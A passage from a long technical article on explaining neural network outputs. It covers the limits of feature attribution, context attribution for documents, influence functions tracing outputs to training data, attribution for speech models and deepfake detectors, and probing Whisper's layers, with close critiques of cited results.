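Under these conditions, two models can get the same score whichever two ways they respond to small changes in an input, even if one model's output rises and the other's falls. The proof keeps each model's behaviour near that input and changes it further away until the score comes out as required. No test based on the score alone can therefore be guaranteed to beat random guessing at how a model responds.

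That is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether that input affected the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

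The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. It is also always possible to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, as long as the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would show whether it responds to a 5% change in any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects caught.

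Deleting a word also involves rerunning the model, so it correctly measures the effect of that one deletion. The proof doesn't cover words that are simply present or absent, but the risk remains. In "not good", for example, the Shapley value of "good" is +1, yet deleting the word raises the rating.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, two equally good models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the other, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The core argument is four lines long and has been verified by the proof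 checker Lean.

### Long answers and supplied documents

Researchers usually explain a long answer one sentence at a time. The score they explain is the sentence's log-probability, given the prompt and everything the model wrote before it. When the user has supplied a document, finding the passages that raised this score is called context attribution.

*ContextCite*, a widely used method, applies LIME's idea to documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

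1. Divide the document into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove random sets of them, and each time run the model once to see how the probability of its original answer changes.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the changes, using a technique (Lasso) that sets most of the weights to zero.
4. Use the remaining weights as the attribution scores.

The third step relies on the assumption that only a few sentences matter for any one statement. In its analysis, *ContextCite* (2024) counts a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the statement's probability by at least a factor of two.

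In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and has to find Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It correctly answers 21 yards and lists all three of his distances. Their attention method and a ContextCite-style fit with 256 removals both highlight the relevant words in the report, but averaged attention scores a seemingly arbitrary word highest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a reasoning model's intermediate text to find which of its written thoughts affected the final answer.

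The linear datamodeling score is a common way to grade context attributions. The evaluator removes many random sets of passages, predicts each result by adding up the attribution scores of the remaining passages, and checks whether the predictions rank the results correctly. A perfect ranking scores 1. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on one question-answering dataset.

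A high grade means that the scores predict what happens when text is removed. The scores may still not show whether a passage supports the answer. Suppose the document says that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, and the chatbot already learned this in training. Removing the sentence hardly changes the answer, so it gets a score near zero, just like an irrelevant sentence.

To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked the models questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from texts held out of the training. Four attribution methods ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training, with an overlap between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new. The best result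 was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Short extra training may not store knowledge the way the original training does, but it let the researchers control what the models had learned.

A citation in a chatbot's answer may point to a passage that affected the answer (contributive attribution) or to one that merely agrees with it (corroborative attribution). *CiteEval* (2025) sorts answer sentences by origin, and assigns a sentence to the model's own knowledge only if nothing in the question, the retrieved text or the rest of the answer supports it. It would therefore count the Springfield sentence as coming from the document, even if the model had ignored the document. That may be good enough for a user checking facts, but not for an investigator asking why the model gave the answer.

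Yu, Xing and colleagues say in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) that there is still no reliable way to verify that retrieved text determined an answer. They compare a model's internal states with and without the text, and find differences linked to whether the model saw the text in training. The differences are a useful clue, but they don't identify the source of a particular answer.

### Tracing an output to training examples

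If the knowledge came from the model's weights, the next step is to look for the training examples behind it. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Testing every example this way would take one training run per example, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

To see how the estimate works, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3, by minimising half the squared error. At 3, the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing one of three examples takes away a third of the total weight, so the estimate moves the parameter by a third of −3, from 3 to 2. The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the method treats removing an example as a tiny change. With thousands of examples, the error in this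 model nearly disappears.

For a neural network, the influence of training example z on an output z′ is

> influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the training example z influences the parameters, and ∇L(z′) shows how changes in the parameters would affect the loss on the output z′. The Hessian H is a table of how the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, placed between the two gradients, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A positive result means that removing z should make the output less likely.

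The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Language models rarely meet these conditions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that example.

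The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid computing it in full, all of which use compressed gradients. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates a correction from how the gradients vary together. K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer from much smaller tables. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists further approaches, including ones that follow the model through its training or retrain it on random subsets of the data.

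Researchers also check the estimates by retraining models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from 100 training runs, each on a random half of a small Wikipedia dataset. It adds up the influence scores of the examples in each half and checks whether the totals rank the resulting losses correctly, as the linear datamodeling score does for documents. In a second test, it removes the top-ranked examples, trains GPT-2 further on the rest, and compares the result with that of removing random examples.

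The results are mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* found that removing influential sentences hurt a model's grammar more than removing random ones, even though the influential sentences didn't contain the constructions being tested. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data in language models.

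Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the source of the Warsaw example, tested whether the top-ranked sentences were the ones the model had learned from. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on all the data and one without the sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

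The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for agreement between a noun and "himself" or "herself" and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Others looked like side effects of the method. For facts, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This is probably because the scores are adjusted for gradient size, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

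These figures come from a contrastive score, which subtracts a sentence's influence on a wrong version from its influence on the right one. Ranking by influence on the right version alone was not enough for "himself" and for words such as "anymore". The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once, although influence scores can change from one training run to the next.

Finding the documents that support a fact is still difficult with larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. They also cite evidence that BM25, a standard keyword search, finds sentences stating a fact better than TrackStar does. A keyword search is therefore a better starting point for finding the page that contains a claim. An influence score is more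 useful for finding text that shaped the answer without stating it.

Repetition makes both the scores and the tests harder to interpret. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that redundant examples lower attribution performance. If the same wrong capital appears on a thousand pages, removing any one of them may not change the model's answer, just as removing "terrible" from a review that also contains "awful" changes little. To find out whether the pages caused the error, an investigator would have to remove them all and retrain the model.

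## Finding which parts of a recording mattered

Attribution for speech requires choices that don't arise for text. Removing a word from a recording leaves a gap, unlike in a text, so the investigator has to either fill it or join the two ends. They also have to choose which form of the sound to score, how much to remove at a time, what to put in any gap, and how to turn hundreds of small scores into a readable explanation.

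### What to cut and what to put in the gap

Scores for a spectrogram are more useful than scores for individual waveform samples, which are too fine-grained to interpret. Spectrogram scores can show, for example, that the hiss of an "s" mattered but the hum of a fan at the same moment didn't. They can be computed even for a model that takes waveforms as input. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) did this for wav2vec 2.0 in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, by placing a standard spectrogram-to-waveform conversion in front of the model.

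Short pieces give precise locations, but removing one often changes the output very little because the neighbouring frames contain nearly the same information. Removing whole words has larger effects and gives results that are easier to read, but it requires word boundaries. These usually come from a forced aligner, a second model that matches a transcript to the audio. If the aligner starts "rice" 50 milliseconds too late, part of the word stays in the recording when it is removed.

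Every filler has its own problems:

- **Silence.** Setting the waveform to zero is simple, but even a quiet room has some noise, so real recordings rarely contain long runs of exact zeros. Some speech synthesisers do produce them, and Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, warn that detectors of fake speech can learn to rely on this. Blanking out part of a genuine recording could therefore make it look fake to such a detector. Whisper, as we saw, sometimes invents sentences when it gets silence.
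- **Noise.** Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, added white noise to the command "Turn up the bedroom heat" without cutting anything. The model's probability for "bedroom" as the location fell by 0.97 on average.
- **Average energy.** Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, set the removed parts of a spectrogram to the recording's mean energy. Their models had seen the same kind of gap in training, so it was less likely to confuse them. Even so, heavy masking caused such long invented passages that the researchers capped the word error rate at 100%.
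- **A neighbouring stretch.** Copying room noise from a nearby pause keeps the background natural, but the joins can click, and many recordings have no clean pause to copy.

An abrupt cut to silence can also resemble the start of a consonant, because a "p" or a "t" begins with a brief closure of the mouth. Repeating the test with a second filler helps check for this. If "rice" gets a high score with both silence and average energy, the filler is less likely to be responsible for the score.

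The method used to combine frame scores into word scores can change which word ranks highest. Suppose "rice" covers 15 encoder vectors, three of which score 1 and the rest 0, while "the" covers four vectors that each score 0.5. "Rice" ranks higher if the scores are added (3 to 2) or if only the highest score is used (1 to 0.5), but "the" ranks higher if they are averaged (0.5 to 0.2). Shen and colleagues averaged the scores so that long words wouldn't score higher merely because of their length.

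### Removing words and changing the voice

Pastor and colleagues apply deletion to speech by silencing one word at a time and measuring the drop in probability. They explained a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to identify the action, object and location in a spoken command. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", which the model understood correctly, the scores were:

| Model's output | "Turn" | "up" | "the" | "bedroom" | "heat" |
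|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

In each row, the expected word has the highest score. But for the action, "the" scores slightly higher than "turn". The model may actually use "the", the aligner may have included the end of "up" in the segment for "the", or the cut itself may have disturbed the model. We can't tell which from the table.

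Across the dataset, silencing the highlighted words lowered the probability of the chosen action by 0.619 on average, compared with 0.294 for randomly chosen words. Keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 0.158, compared with 0.474 for randomly chosen words. The method did less well on emotion recognition, where keeping only the highlighted words lowered the probability by 0.311, probably because emotion is spread across the whole utterance.

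To test for influences other than words, Pastor and colleagues also changed the pitch, speed, echo and background noise of the whole recording. Speeding up the bedroom command lowered the probability of "increase" by 0.19 but hardly affected the object or location. Changing the pitch made almost no difference, either for this command or on average across the dataset. These are direct experiments, so they are easier to interpret than most attributions. The noise result shows that the model is fragile in noise, but not why it chose "bedroom" in a clean recording.

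Explanations of emotion classifiers can also be made by removing frequency bands instead of words. Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025), in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, divided recordings into eight bands of 1,000 hertz each and used LIME to weight them. They compared the weights for two kinds of classifier on three collections of acted speech. The weights did not differ significantly in 8 of 12 comparisons between classifiers on the same collection, but this was true of only 9 of 24 comparisons between collections. Each comparison used only ten recordings per emotion, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the weights agreed. The researchers also trained separate classifiers on each collection, so the explanations may have differed between collections because the classifiers did.

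### Nine copies of the same classifier

It is hard to trust a method's answers if they differ under similar conditions. Shen and colleagues tested this by training wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. Two tasks depend on the voice: identifying which of 40 people is speaking, and whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The third was understanding spoken commands, with separate outputs for the action, object and location. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

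They then explained the same recordings in all nine models with plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and deletion. LIME and deletion removed 10 milliseconds at a time. For each pair of models, they took the highest-scoring 20% of positions in each model and measured what fraction the two shared. A fraction of 1 means complete agreement, and random scores would give about 0.2.

Agreement was mostly below 0.6, whether the scores were for the waveform, the spectrogram or the vectors from wav2vec 2.0's first stage. Integrated gradients generally did best, but didn't exceed 0.5 on most tasks. The exception was the speaker's gender, where it reached about 0.7 using the first-stage vectors, though that varied a lot between pairs of models. LIME was often barely better than chance.

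Averaging the scores for small pieces of the recording into word scores didn't help. Agreement stayed below 0.6 even on the command tasks, where one would expect the models to rely on the same words. It rose sharply when the researchers removed whole words instead of averaging afterwards, as Pastor and colleagues do, though it improved less on the location task than on the other two. No combination of method and input was consistently reliable on the voice tasks.

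Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods are generally unreliable for speech, except when one removes whole words in a task that depends on words. Removing a word and measuring the effect is more reliable than measuring hundreds of tiny effects and averaging them, because the tiny effects are mostly noise and averaging didn't remove it.

The test assumes that all nine models rely on the same parts of a recording, which may be false. A speaker's gender is audible in almost every vowel, so two models could reach the same answer from different vowels. The models agreed less on recordings that at least one of them got wrong, especially in the gender task, so they weren't interchangeable. Some of the low agreement may therefore reflect real differences between the models. Even then, a heat map from one model is a poor guide to another model trained the same way.

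### Explaining a transcript

Because a recogniser's decoder uses both the sound and the text written so far, SPES, the method of Fucci and colleagues, scores the two separately for every token:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring points with similar energy, so that a patch can follow the shape of a vowel or a hiss. SPES does this at three sizes, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second.
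2. Set a random half of the patches to the mean energy, keep the earlier text fixed and run the model. Repeat this 20,000 times.
3. Each time, measure how far the probabilities for the next token moved.
4. Score each patch by the average movement over the runs in which it was masked.

SPES then does the same for the earlier text, blanking random tokens 2,000 times.

The third step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With P for the original probabilities and Q for the new ones, it is

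> KL = Σ P · log(P / Q), summed over all tokens

Suppose the model gives "rice" 0.8, "lice" 0.1 and "mice" 0.1. Masking one patch changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and masking another changes them to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.39 both times, although the first patch kept the model from writing "lice" and the second kept it from writing "mice". SPES therefore finds the sound that mattered to the prediction as a whole. To explain why the model wrote "rice" rather than "lice", it is better to use a score with a foil, such as the one Conti and colleagues used for gendered translations.

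Fucci and colleagues tested SPES by blanking the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram first, 5% at a time, and measuring how quickly the transcripts got worse. On a scale where 100 is best, SPES scored 92.5. Scoring single points of the spectrogram instead of patches gave 71.4, and an older method that covers the spectrogram in noise except for random "bubbles" gave 65.0. The test blanks the sound in the same way as SPES, which may give SPES an advantage over the noise method. Replacing the divergence with the change in the chosen token's probability lowered SPES's score to 87.4, and replacing the shaped patches with a regular grid lowered it to 90.7.

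The maps also make phonetic sense. "So" and "no" differ only in their first sound. The scores for "so" were high at frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy, while those for "no" peaked near 300 hertz, where the hum of an "n" has its energy. As expected, punctuation marks had scattered maps with no clear source in the sound. The word "years" also had a scattered map, and the model often seemed to predict it from a number just before it. Looking at both sets of scores can therefore help show whether a word came mainly from the recording or from the text so far.

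### Using cross-attention instead

SPES is slow. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) needed about 27 hours on one graphics processor to explain a small recogniser's transcripts of three hours of speech, and six to eight days for their largest model. Producing the transcripts took only minutes and also yielded the cross-attention weights. Many programs already use these weights to estimate when each word was spoken, so it would be convenient if they also explained the words.

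To find out, Papi and colleagues compared the attention weights with SPES maps for three models with 125, 474 and 878 million parameters. The smallest transcribes English, and the other two transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. They reduced each SPES map to one score per time step by taking the highest value, which had worked better than averaging, and then correlated these scores with the attention weights.

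Individual attention heads were unreliable. In the smallest model, the best one reached a correlation of 0.52, and several were close to zero. Averaging all the heads in the last layer gave 0.59. Averaging across heads and layers in the larger models gave 0.62 to 0.63 for English transcription, about 0.49 for Italian and about 0.55 for translation.

The encoder may have mixed information from "white" into the vectors for "rice" before cross-attention used them, which would explain some of the gap. Papi and colleagues therefore made a second set of maps by blanking encoder vectors instead of sound. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, so mixing in the encoder accounts for only part of the mismatch.

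Papi and colleagues interpret these results to mean that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance and 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. That is generous, because these figures are correlations, and a correlation of 0.6 means that the two maps share 36% of their variance. SPES also only estimates what the model used, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in SPES.

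The deletion test is easier to interpret. On the smallest model, cross-attention scored 41.2, SPES maps reduced to time steps scored 52.9, and full SPES maps scored 91.3. Most of the difference between cross-attention and full SPES therefore comes from the pitch bands, which cross-attention lacks. Cross-attention takes little compute and can show roughly when a word occurred, but it can't separate a voice from a noise at the same moment.

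Newer methods try to make attention more informative by choosing which heads to rely on. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, LEAF-X, on Whisper-large-v3. LEAF-X gives more weight to heads that concentrate on a few frames. In its basic form, a head's weight is 1 − H / log T, where H is the entropy of its attention, a measure of how spread out it is, and T is the number of frames. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 1,500 of Whisper's encoder vectors gets a weight of 0, while one that spreads it evenly over the 15 vectors for "rice" gets 0.63. LEAF-X then combines the layers, multiplies the attention by its gradients, and can switch off each layer's cross-attention in turn to measure how much the token depended on it.

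LEAF-X scored 0.45 on its deletion measure, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for raw attention, 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.72 for LIME. The closest competitor, another method that combines attention with gradients, scored 0.51. The estimated variation between runs was 0.03 to 0.07, so LEAF-X clearly beats raw attention, but its lead over the closest competitor is uncertain. LEAF-X also produced the most concentrated explanations, partly because it was designed to. Ranjan and colleagues didn't test whether people find the explanations useful.

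### Why a detector calls a voice fake

Suppose a bank or a court has a recording that a detector has labelled synthetic, with a heat map highlighting the stretch from 1.20 to 1.35 seconds. The analyst knows where to listen, but not whether the evidence is a vowel, a hiss or a pause, or what is wrong with it. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, similarly criticise audio explanations in general for showing which part of the input mattered but not what the model's internal units represent.

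In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) link the heat map to phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. They use Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activity at each moment by the gradient of the chosen output, and make one map for "genuine" and one for "fake". Whisper transcribes the recording, a forced aligner marks the phonemes and pauses, and the software averages the map over each one. An analyst can then see, for example, that the evidence for "fake" lies mostly in the "s" sounds.

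They applied this to more than 680,000 recordings, most of them fakes from 16 different attacks. The detector's equal error rate was 8.5%, meaning that it mislabels 8.5% of genuine recordings and 8.5% of fakes when its threshold is set to make the two rates equal. No single sound identified the fakes. The attack affected how important many phonemes were, most of all the vowel in "go", where it explained 13.5% of the variation. The most important phonemes also differed between speakers.

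Pauses and other non-speech received between 7% and 25% of the attribution, depending on the attack. Taylor and colleagues link this to the difficulty of imitating natural pauses, but exact zeros in synthetic silence could also contribute. Chhibber and colleagues trimmed silence from the same collection for that reason.

Phoneme labels can show an analyst that the evidence is in the "s" sounds, but not what is wrong with those sounds. Taylor and colleagues leave comparing the highlighted phonemes with measurable acoustic faults to future work. They also warn that Grad-CAM doesn't establish causes and that the aligner may make mistakes on strongly synthetic speech. Removing the highlighted phonemes and running the detector again would be a good next test.

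Chhibber and colleagues instead build the phonetic categories into the detector. It has 61 slots, one for each type of speech sound or pause, and bases its decision on a weighted sum of them, so an analyst can read off the weights. On a standard test collection, its equal error rate was 7.5%, compared with 7.0% for a similar detector without the slots. The researchers also trained versions limited to one group of sounds. The version using stops, such as "p" and "t", had the lowest error rate, at 6.6%, and the one using vowels had the highest, at 8.2%.

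Vowels are near the top of Taylor and colleagues' list, but the two results don't conflict. Taylor and colleagues ranked sounds by how much their importance changes between attacks, while Chhibber and colleagues measured how well each group works alone. The two studies also used different detectors and collections.

The built-in weights were almost identical for genuine and fake recordings on the standard collection, so they show which slots the detector relies on but not what made a particular voice seem fake. Also, in the published algorithm, the slot for "t" can draw on every frame of the recording, not just those that contain a "t", so a high weight on "t" is weaker evidence about that sound than it seems.

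### Explanations played back as sound

Few people can read a spectrogram, so several research groups turn explanations back into audio. The listener hears only the part of the recording that supposedly led to the label, such as a dog's bark without the church bells behind it. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) builds such explanations from learned sound components. *LMAC-TD* (2024) produces a waveform directly, using a network designed to separate sound sources.

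The evidence that these explanations help people is thin. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), 15 people rated how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the given label. They preferred the new method to an earlier one, and more strongly when the new method had extra training. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (2023) compared its explanations with those of the same earlier method in a study of 22 people, which also used mixtures of sounds.

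Listeners can judge whether an explanation sounds like a dog, but not whether the classifier used the bark. Participants in the first study were also told to pay attention to audio quality, so a clean recording of the wrong evidence could still get a good rating. These ratings measure plausibility, while testing faithfulness requires changing the sound and running the classifier again.

It is also unclear how well the approach would work for speech. Hjuler and colleagues point out that *audioLIME*, an earlier method that separates a recording into its sources, doesn't suit emotional speech from one person, because there is only one source. Playing back a single word is easy, but if a classifier labels a sentence angry because of its overall pitch, there may be no separate sound to play.

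## Reading what a layer contains

An attribution might trace Whisper's output "lice" to the 0.3 seconds in which a Welsh speaker said "rice", but it doesn't show whether the model's activations reflected the accent, or at which layer the sound turned into a word. To find out, we have to read the activations themselves. Tools for this include probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise one property, such as accent, and lenses, which convert activations into words, usually without labelled examples.

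### Training a probe

To probe Whisper's encoder for accent, an investigator collects recordings with known accents, runs each one through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The investigator usually averages the encoder's vectors into one for the whole recording. In Whisper-large-v3, that vector has 1,280 entries. A linear probe scores each accent by multiplying every entry by a weight and adding up the products, then picks the accent with the highest score:

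> scores = W · h + b

Here h is the activation. Training the probe adjusts the numbers W and b but doesn't change the speech model. The investigator measures the probe's accuracy on new recordings and repeats the procedure at every layer.

Averaging the vectors over a whole recording works for accent, which lasts throughout. To study a property of a single word, the investigator has to find where the word starts and ends and keep only the vectors in between.

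The choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of classifier. If all the Welsh recordings come from one microphone, the probe can score well by detecting the microphone. It can also score well by identifying speakers who appear in both the training and the test recordings. Picking the best of 32 layers by test accuracy favours layers that scored well by chance, so the layer needs to be chosen on a separate set of recordings.

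### What to compare the accuracy with

A probe can get 97% of answers right because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "rice" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Nothing about English makes "rice" a preposition, so the probe has to memorise the list. They call the gap between the real and the control accuracy selectivity:

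| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large network does almost as well on the nonsense labels. The control also changed which of ELMo's layers looked best. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise their labels.

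Random labels are also a flawed control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but gets only one label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry the identity of each word, which is most of what a probe needs to memorise random labels, yet the control assumes that activations can't help with them.

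The simplest control for speech is to shuffle the labels among the recordings, since a recording has no fixed vocabulary to relabel. It helps to shuffle only within groups that share a possible shortcut, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for text. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still scored higher than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For accent, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among recordings from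 the same microphone.

Shuffled labels show how much a probe can memorise, but not whether the model's training contributed anything. To test that, the investigator can probe an untrained copy of the model, which has the same design but random weights. Random weights still mix the numbers of the spectrogram in a regular way, so much of the information survives. If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on some property with the untrained copy and 95% with the real model, training has added only five percentage points.

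A simple acoustic measure is also a useful baseline for a probe. Average pitch alone separates most men's voices from most women's, so a probe for the speaker's gender should be more accurate than a pitch threshold before anyone treats its result as a finding about the model. For background noise, the baseline could be the loudness of the pauses.

None of these controls can show that the model uses the property. The recording contains everything about the speaker that any later layer could contain, so a successful probe only shows that the information is easy to extract at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reasonably takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but the model may not use a property that its activations encode.

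### Probes on Whisper

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of Whisper-large-v3. They used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, for several tests. Common Voice consists of sentences read aloud by volunteers.

| Property | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman speaking | Encoder, 25 | 94.6% |
| Clean or difficult recording | Encoder, 27 | 90.0% |
| Which of four accents | Encoder, 22 | 97.0% |
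| Speech or no speech | Decoder, 10–28 | 100% |
| Perfect or bad transcript, LibriSpeech | Decoder, 22 | 93.4% |
| Perfect or bad transcript, Common Voice | Decoder, 22 | 88.1% |

They also asked Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as using the same encoder, whether the speaker was a man or a woman. It was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the probe. They conclude that the model "knows more than it explicitly shows". This may be true, but the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples, while Qwen2-Audio was given only the question. The 500 test clips also come from a part of LibriSpeech with 40 speakers, or about 12 clips each. If Qwen2-Audio answered on the same clips, errors on the clips of fewer than three speakers could account for the whole gap.

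LibriSpeech divides speakers into "clean" and "other", the "difficult" group, according to how many errors an older recogniser made on their speech. A probe that separates the two groups may therefore be detecting accents or reading styles as well as noise.

The accent result in Glazer and colleagues' main text doesn't match their appendix. The text gives 97.0% at layer 22, on 337 test clips. The appendix has no row for layer 22, but it gives 79.0% at layer 20 and its highest figure, 82.5%, at layer 25. The two sets of figures may come from different tests, since the appendix's scores for individual accents are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 clips per accent, or 200 in total. Until somebody explains the difference, it seems safer to say that accent is readable than to rely on 97%.

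The transcript probe is the most interesting for practical purposes because it could flag errors without a correct transcript. It reads the decoder's residual stream at the end-of-transcript marker. Glazer and colleagues say they used 400 samples, made up of 150 transcripts without errors and the 200 with the highest word error rates, but those add up to 350. Most of the accuracies in the appendix fit a test set of 90, which is 30% of 300, so the team may have used 150 of each kind. With 90 test clips, an accuracy of 93.4% means six mistakes, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

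At layer 22, this probe was also right on 100% of its training examples. With 1,280 weights and at most 280 examples, it could fit almost any labels, including random ones. Its accuracy on new clips shows that it did more than memorize, but the paper reports no control with shuffled labels and no comparison with an untrained copy of Whisper or an acoustic baseline for any of these tasks.

Another missing comparison is a classifier that is given only the transcript. By the end marker, the decoder has generated the whole text, and its activations reflect that text. Glazer and colleagues matched the length distributions of good and bad transcripts, but bad transcripts may still read strangely. The same problem affects the perfect score on speech and non-speech. When Whisper outputs text for noise, it often produces stock phrases, and a probe could separate those from audiobook sentences without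 any information about the sound. The two classes also came from different collections of recordings.

The transcript result covers only the extremes, so it doesn't show whether a probe would catch one wrong drug name in an otherwise perfect dictation. A high error rate also doesn't necessarily mean the model invented words, since mishearing one name in a four-word sentence gives an error rate of 25%. The method works less well on Qwen2-Audio, where it scores 70.2% on LibriSpeech and 83.6% on Common Voice.

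### From sound to meaning

The standard account of what a speech encoder's layers contain comes from wav2vec 2.0. In 2021, Ankita Pasad, Ju-Chieh Chou and Karen Livescu compared each of its layers with acoustic measures, phonemes, words and word meanings. The early layers resembled the spectrogram. Information about phonemes was strongest in later layers, and information about words and their meanings was strongest later still. The last layers became more like the sound again, which makes sense because wav2vec 2.0 learns by identifying hidden stretches of sound. Training the model to transcribe speech weakened this effect. These results are now dated, and they may not apply to Whisper. It learned from transcripts from the start, so there is no obvious reason for its last layers to become more like the sound again.

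In Whisper, information about meaning becomes easier to read towards the end of the encoder. Glazer and colleagues synthesised single words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Average accuracy peaked at 85.6% in the last encoder layer, though some pairs were already easy to separate around layers 18 to 21. The paper gives the number of pairs as 66 in one place and 47 in another, but its 11 categories would make 55. The test sets appear to contain about 30 words each, judging by listed accuracies such as 93.3% and 96.7%, so one word would change the accuracy by about 3.3 points.

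The probes may also have separated the categories partly by sound. Countries were the easiest category, and many country names end in "-ia" or "-land". But academic subjects have typical endings too, such as "-ology", and they averaged only 73.0%. A fairer test would compare words that sound alike but differ in meaning.

The layers for accent, gender and recording quality (22, 25 and 27) are also fairly late. Words and voice are both readable near the output of Whisper's encoder, so the encoder doesn't simply discard the voice as it moves from sound to words. This fits what Jo and colleagues found when different people spoke the same lines.

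### The logit lens
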